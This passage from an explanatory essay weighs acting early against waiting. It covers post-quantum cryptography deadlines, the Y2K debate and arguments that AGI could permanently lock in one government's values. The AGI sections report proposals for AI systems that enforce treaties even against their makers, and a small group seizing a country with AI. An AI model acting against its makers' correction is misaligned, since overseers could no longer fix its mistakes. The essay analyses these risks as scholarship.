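The deadlines are demanding compared with the pace of past transitions. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's finding that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. Counting from August 2024, the same pace would mean finishing between 2034 and 2044. Companies must first add the new algorithms to their products, and then customers must buy those products and fit them into older systems. An October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that many agencies had not prepared adequately or fully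 identified which of their systems were vulnerable.

Mosca's inequality can be used to test the deadlines. If secrets must last ten years and agencies protect their most important systems by the end of 2030, no message will be exposed while it still matters as long as a large enough quantum computer arrives after 2040. If it arrives at the end of 2035, an attacker could read five years of recorded messages that are still sensitive. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called 2031 "too late. Way too late." Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports the 2030 and 2035 dates because he prefers security not to depend on slow progress in quantum computing.

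Some early choices may be impossible to correct. Babbush and colleagues estimate that 1.7 million bitcoins sit behind an early type of lock that exposes the owner's public key. Many of the owners have died or lost their private keys, so they cannot move the coins to a safer type of lock, whereas a bank could give its customers new security codes. Bitcoin's users could change the rules to make such coins unusable, but they would have to agree to destroy other people's property.

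### The year 2000 problem and the precaution that works

When a precaution succeeds, critics often conclude that it was unnecessary. The best-known example is the year 2000 problem. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

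The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the Y2K spending had been wasteful. Countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent far less, yet they had few serious failures. Many small businesses and schools had also done little to prepare and had little trouble. If the danger had been as great as consultants claimed, they should all have suffered more.

A short calculation shows why this comparison is valuable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the problem was serious, and that repairs would prevent 95 per cent of disasters. A quiet New Year in a country that made the repairs lowers the estimated chance of a serious problem only to 49 per cent, because the night would probably have been quiet either way. If a serious problem had an 80 per cent chance of causing disaster in a country without repairs, a quiet night there would lower the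 estimate from 50 to 17 per cent.

However, the countries that did little were still partly prepared. They used software that American and European companies had already corrected, and they could copy methods that others had paid to develop. They also relied less on old computers to run their banks and power stations. A US Senate committee gave similar reasons in its final report, which called the outcome a "crisis averted". If repairs made elsewhere had cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 30 per cent, a quiet night would lower the chance that the problem was serious only to 41 per cent.

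More direct evidence came from engineers who set computers' clocks forward and found real faults. Some faults also went unrepaired. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. Large, old systems probably needed repairing in advance, but many smaller organisations could probably have waited and repaired whatever broke.

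Post-quantum cryptography will be harder to judge. Nobody can test systems in advance against a code-breaking quantum computer that does not yet exist, and a spy agency that later uses one to decrypt recorded messages will not announce it. If the new encryption works, the public may never learn whether it was needed.

### Exponential growth, lasting equipment and long lead times

Delay is expensive in these cases for different reasons, and the cost rises at different speeds:

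| Case | What builds up during a delay | Effect of doubling the delay |
|---|---|---|
| An epidemic that doubles every three days | Infections | From 5 times as many after one week to 25 times after two |
| The country with 100 coal plants | Plants that must close early | From 125 lost plant-years after 10 years to 500 after 20 |
| Messages under Mosca's inequality | Recordings that an attacker can read later | From one extra year of exposed messages to two |
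| The year 2000 problem | Repairs still to do before a fixed date | Little harm until too little time is left to finish |

In an epidemic, even good information may come too late to be worth waiting for. British officials learned a great deal between 9 and 16 March 2020, but infections grew severalfold that week. The useful preparation had to be done before the first case: building testing laboratories, developing vaccine methods and discussing a plan for restrictions with ministers.

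In cryptography, each year of delay does about as much harm as the one before, so waiting can be worthwhile if it brings better information. Organisations that waited for NIST to finish its competition left some more messages exposed to later decryption, but they avoided committing to SIKE, a candidate that was broken in 2022. The case for waiting became much weaker in 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards. The main problem now is the long lead time, which an organisation can shorten by listing the systems that will need to change, even before it chooses an algorithm.

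Coal plants fall between the two. In 1996, waiting for cheaper technology made sense for some existing plants, but every new plant increased later costs. A country could therefore stop building coal plants long before it began closing old ones.

The examples probably make delay look more harmful than it usually is. Governments hold public inquiries after disasters, but nobody investigates a delay that did no damage. The 1976 swine influenza programme is an unusual case of acting too soon because it hurt people visibly enough for the government to study it.

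The government with the thirty-year forecast can judge whether to wait by asking what will build up in the meantime. If people are installing equipment that lasts forty years, or an adversary is collecting material that the new technology will unlock, delay is already doing harm. If nothing is building up and the work would take five years, the government can spend the first decade or more training people and watching the technology develop, as long as it expects to recognise the technology at least five years before it arrives.

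## Arguments about transformative AI and permanent lock-in

Most of the early choices described so far lasted for decades or centuries, and people could usually abandon them if they were willing to pay for the change. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a government make choices that last for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

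### A definition based on uncertainty

The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022. They say a feature of the world is locked in from a certain time if people had good reason before then to be uncertain about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less reason afterwards.

Suppose that ten languages are equally likely to become the world's only language. If a war raises one language's chance to 95 per cent, that language is locked in from the end of the war, even though most people still speak other languages. The first section defines lock-in as a state that people are unlikely to leave, and that definition would not apply until everyone spoke the language. *What is Lock-in*, a survey of definitions, quotes a simpler definition from an interview with Finnveden, under which a property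 is locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time.

The longer definition has two weaknesses. Somebody has to decide how large a fall in uncertainty counts as lock-in, so no sharp line separates it from ordinary path dependence. The definition also treats a society that fixed its values in a panic the same as one that debated them for centuries and is now unlikely to change them.

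### Why earlier regimes ended

Finnveden and his colleagues list four things that have ended or changed past regimes, and explain how each might stop mattering:

| Source of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and their owners can copy them |
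| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Important inventions become rare once people have made most of them |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Robots could replace the soldiers |

The evidence about ageing is mixed. Economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people did not age. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

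### How an AI could enforce a constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill describes the process step by step in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his example, one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives the AGI the goal of enforcing it. The government then builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places. Whenever it suspects that the working systems' goals have changed, it loads an original copy and asks for its judgement, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

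Engineers already know how to store information this reliably. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being damaged, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred million. This works only if the copies fail independently. If training gave all of them the same misunderstanding of the constitution, the majority vote would be wrong too.

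Finnveden and colleagues are confident about information storage and a dominant government's ability to defend itself, but less sure that an AI could keep its goals while it learned. Any system that ran a country for centuries would have to learn new facts, and new experiences can change human values. They suggest resetting AI systems often and having other AI systems supervise them. As a last resort, the government could prevent its AI from considering questions that might change the AI's goals. They conclude that a government could, more likely than not, eliminate these changes in goals, but they do not claim that anybody will try.

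A world government may not be necessary. MacAskill notes that one country could use the same method within its own borders, and that two countries could have their AI systems jointly enforce a treaty.

### Control over people and space

MacAskill also describes ways of controlling the future that do not depend on enforcement. A ruler who never aged would need no successor. People who could design the next generation, whether digital or biological, could choose its values, so the subjects of a future dictatorship might support it sincerely. Individuals might also alter their own minds, for example to make their faith immune to evidence.

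Settling space could have a similar effect. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches it first can keep it, and an early rule for dividing up the stars would matter indefinitely. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's total output. Energy therefore need not be the obstacle, but nobody has built a probe that could slow down at its destination and construct a factory, or any means of collecting so much sunlight.

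### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines one that can very probably stay in power for ten years. During that time it finds a way to secure the next twenty, during those twenty a way to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anybody has the means to rule for ever.

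Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk declines. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Even in the first case, the risk per year halves with each period, so a government can keep getting safer and still not reach escape velocity.

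MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. If events this century move the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, the variance falls by a third. It also falls by a third on average if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely, and nothing changes otherwise. MacAskill does not derive the figure, so it is best read as his judgement.

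### Whether the effects wash out

MacAskill replies to people who think that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over very long periods. They often make an exception for human extinction because it is irreversible.

MacAskill answers that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth at more than half, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at about half. If those guesses are right, human extinction would leave this part of the universe empty only about a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would therefore mainly affect who lives here. Someone who works to prevent an AI takeover likewise assumes that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. He sees no reason why people could make that judgement but not compare two human futures.

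He also argues that constant change in the past does not show that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. The comparison shows that a constantly changing system can settle, but not that history is such a system.

Most of the evidence discussed earlier supports the objectors' view of the past. The wider economic benefit of early cotton spinning in France had faded by 1896, and Kelly's tests cast doubt on many studies that report longer effects. MacAskill can accept this, because his argument concerns technologies that none of the places studied had. Some losses have been permanent, however, and rulers have found it easier to destroy a set of values for good than to keep their own in force. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209, and the sect had disappeared from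 Europe by 1350.

MacAskill's argument requires both that effects last and that people can predict whether they will be good. He suggests that the American founders may have secured some liberal values for a very long time, if the United States is first to develop AI far beyond human ability and builds those values into the institutions that follow. But their constitution also protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war and an amendment. The constitution's liberal parts may have lasted partly because later generations could correct the rest.

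### Which problems can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be much more capable than people, much early preparation could be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this in their paper on the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI greatly speeds up research, including AI research. They expect it to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A sceptic might say that only alignment, making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, needs work beforehand, because AI can solve the other problems if alignment succeeds and nothing else will matter if it fails.

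MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster, searching for them without AI helps only the patients who need them before then. They also think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait, although a few people should become experts in it.

Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then also control the more powerful AI that other citizens had hoped would help them.

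Early rules can also set precedents. Governments are already writing rules on autonomous weapons, and these rules may affect how many armed drones they build later. Some steps, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or waiting for an election to replace a leader, take years no matter how good the advice is.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both promise to share the benefits of advanced AI while either could still win. Once one had won, it would have little reason to make such a promise.

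### An agreement before the winner is known

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse considers two countries that each have a 50 per cent chance of dominating the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. An agreement to share equally would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

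On these assumptions, the gain from sharing shrinks as one country pulls ahead, but it takes a long time to disappear. The leader would reject an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent, but it might still accept an unequal one. With a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would prefer a guaranteed 9,200 units, with 800 left for its rival, to the gamble.

The result depends heavily on how much the countries dislike risk. If a government valued 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000, it would gain nothing from the agreement. A leader convinced that his country's values should prevail everywhere might value them that way.

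Enforcement is a harder problem, because no higher authority can make two great powers keep their word. Moorhouse suggests that they could grow at matching rates and retaliate against small violations, build AI systems that enforce the agreement even against their makers, or create a joint military force under AI control. He compares the first idea with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. An AI that prevented withdrawal would make an agreement more credible but also harder to correct if it proved to be a mistake.

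### The Outer Space Treaty as a precedent

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite space law to show that early rules can last. They wrote in 2025 that the last significant agreement had gone effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, and that major new ones were likely by about 2027. Judging by the dates, they probably mean the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons into orbit.

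The wording has lasted without amendment, but the ban on territorial claims has been easy to keep because no country has been able to mine the Moon or an asteroid at a profit. The 14-day limit on embryo research was similarly easy to keep until 2016.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill says it is also unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement which states that extraction need not count as a territorial claim. Governments have added these new rules on top of the old text, a process Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

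The Moon Agreement of 1979 was more ambitious and much less successful. It called for an international system to share the benefits of lunar resources, but fewer than twenty countries ever joined, and the United States, Russia and China all stayed out. The contrast fits the argument about uncertainty. When the superpowers signed the first treaty, either might still have won the race to the Moon, but by 1979 the countries closest to using lunar resources could see what they would give up. However, the later treaty also required more of its members, so timing may not explain its failure.

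The nuclear ban is a fairer test because both superpowers could have broken it. As far as anyone knows, neither has. But in 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a United Nations resolution that reaffirmed the ban. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. The treaty is therefore good evidence that an early text can survive for decades, but weak evidence that such a text would restrain a country with much to gain from breaking it.

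### The case that AI will spread slowly

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they expect its effects to take decades. They distinguish three steps, each with its own delays: improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the widespread use of those products.

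They had earlier examined about fifty uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a suspect will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old, partly because newer ones are harder to check. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

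Learning is also slower where mistakes cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because their developers could not let them crash repeatedly. People may also adopt a tool quickly without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now two years old.

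If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, rivals will have time to catch up and people will have time to correct mistakes, as factory owners did with electricity. Preparations made now for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could also address the wrong problems. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial society, but could not have predicted computers. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that this does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes.

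### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares this with keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and they think rivals can match the leading systems within months. Resilience measures such as checking orders for synthetic DNA or improving hospitals' computer security would help whether or not an attacker used AI. In the first section's terms, resilience is a way to prepare without committing to a forecast.

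They also warn that emergency powers over AI could become permanent. In one past case, the American government expanded the FBI's surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, and that system lasted. In another, though, courts and officials later removed restrictions on encryption software.

Slow adoption offers less protection against deliberate harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for companies to reorganise. Nor must a government that wants to entrench itself, since it needs AI in its army and police but not in every office. An AI company can also use its own systems for research before anyone else has them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress is subject to speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually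 at first, they may not continue to resemble those of past technologies.

Armies and police forces are also large organisations, and an error in a weapon can do as much harm as one in a hospital. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may therefore apply to them. But a ruler who feared losing power might accept far more errors than a hospital would.

### When early agreements preserve mistakes

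People may sign an early agreement before they understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse fears that something similar could happen with rights to resources in space, and that people whose labour AI had replaced would be unable to earn back what they had sold.

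Moorhouse proposes several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand an agreement before they can make it. A court, perhaps with help from AI, could later cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when people made them, though it would have to tell foolish decisions from unlucky ones. A society could also forbid anyone to commit more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources. Moorhouse doesn't think any of these safeguards is completely reliable. He favours allowing a few kinds of agreement, especially between great powers, even though those are the hardest to enforce.

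MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless legislators renew them, for example after twenty years. Thomas Jefferson similarly told Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" because the earth belongs to the living. If technology changed ten times as fast as it does now, a twenty-year law would remain in force through two centuries' worth of change at the present rate. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law might instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work.

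MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought them into force in 1973. He says that the interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the organisation. The permanent agreements ended the voting majority that the American member had held at the start.

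Other temporary arrangements have ended differently. A fixed date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it can't ensure that they decide well. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and Congress then let the ban lapse. Congress also set expiry dates for some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, but made most of them permanent in 2006. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining there.

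Moorhouse adds that the new terms will favour whoever has become stronger in the meantime, so countries may race for advantage as the date approaches. Time limits on powers also offer little protection against lock-in escape velocity, because a government that plans to stay in power may need only its first ten years to secure the next twenty.

### Historical evidence and claims without precedent

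The two sides rely on history for different parts of their arguments:

| Premise | Historical evidence | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful people try to stay in power | Plentiful, in many periods and countries | Very little |
| Early rules can last | The Outer Space Treaty and the 14-day limit lasted for decades | Rules that outlast everyone's ability to change them |
| AI will spread slowly | Electricity and computers took decades | AI that does much of the research and reorganisation itself |
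| An AI can preserve a government's values | Engineers can already store data almost without error | An AI that learns for centuries but keeps its goals |
| One country can gain a decisive lead | Weak, since the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years | AI that improves faster than rivals can copy it |

Permanent rule by one government would require several unprecedented developments. Suppose somebody gives each of four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened: AGI arrives this century, its goals can be kept stable, one government or alliance becomes dominant, and it chooses to fix its values. The chance of all four is then 24 per cent. With 40 per cent for each, it is less than 3 per cent. Other routes, such as a lasting division of space between rivals, would raise the total chance of lock-in.

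History can inform the estimate for the last step, but it provides little evidence about the first three. Experiments may help with the second step. Researchers can let an AI system learn for several months and then check whether its goals have changed, but they would still have to guess what would happen over several centuries.
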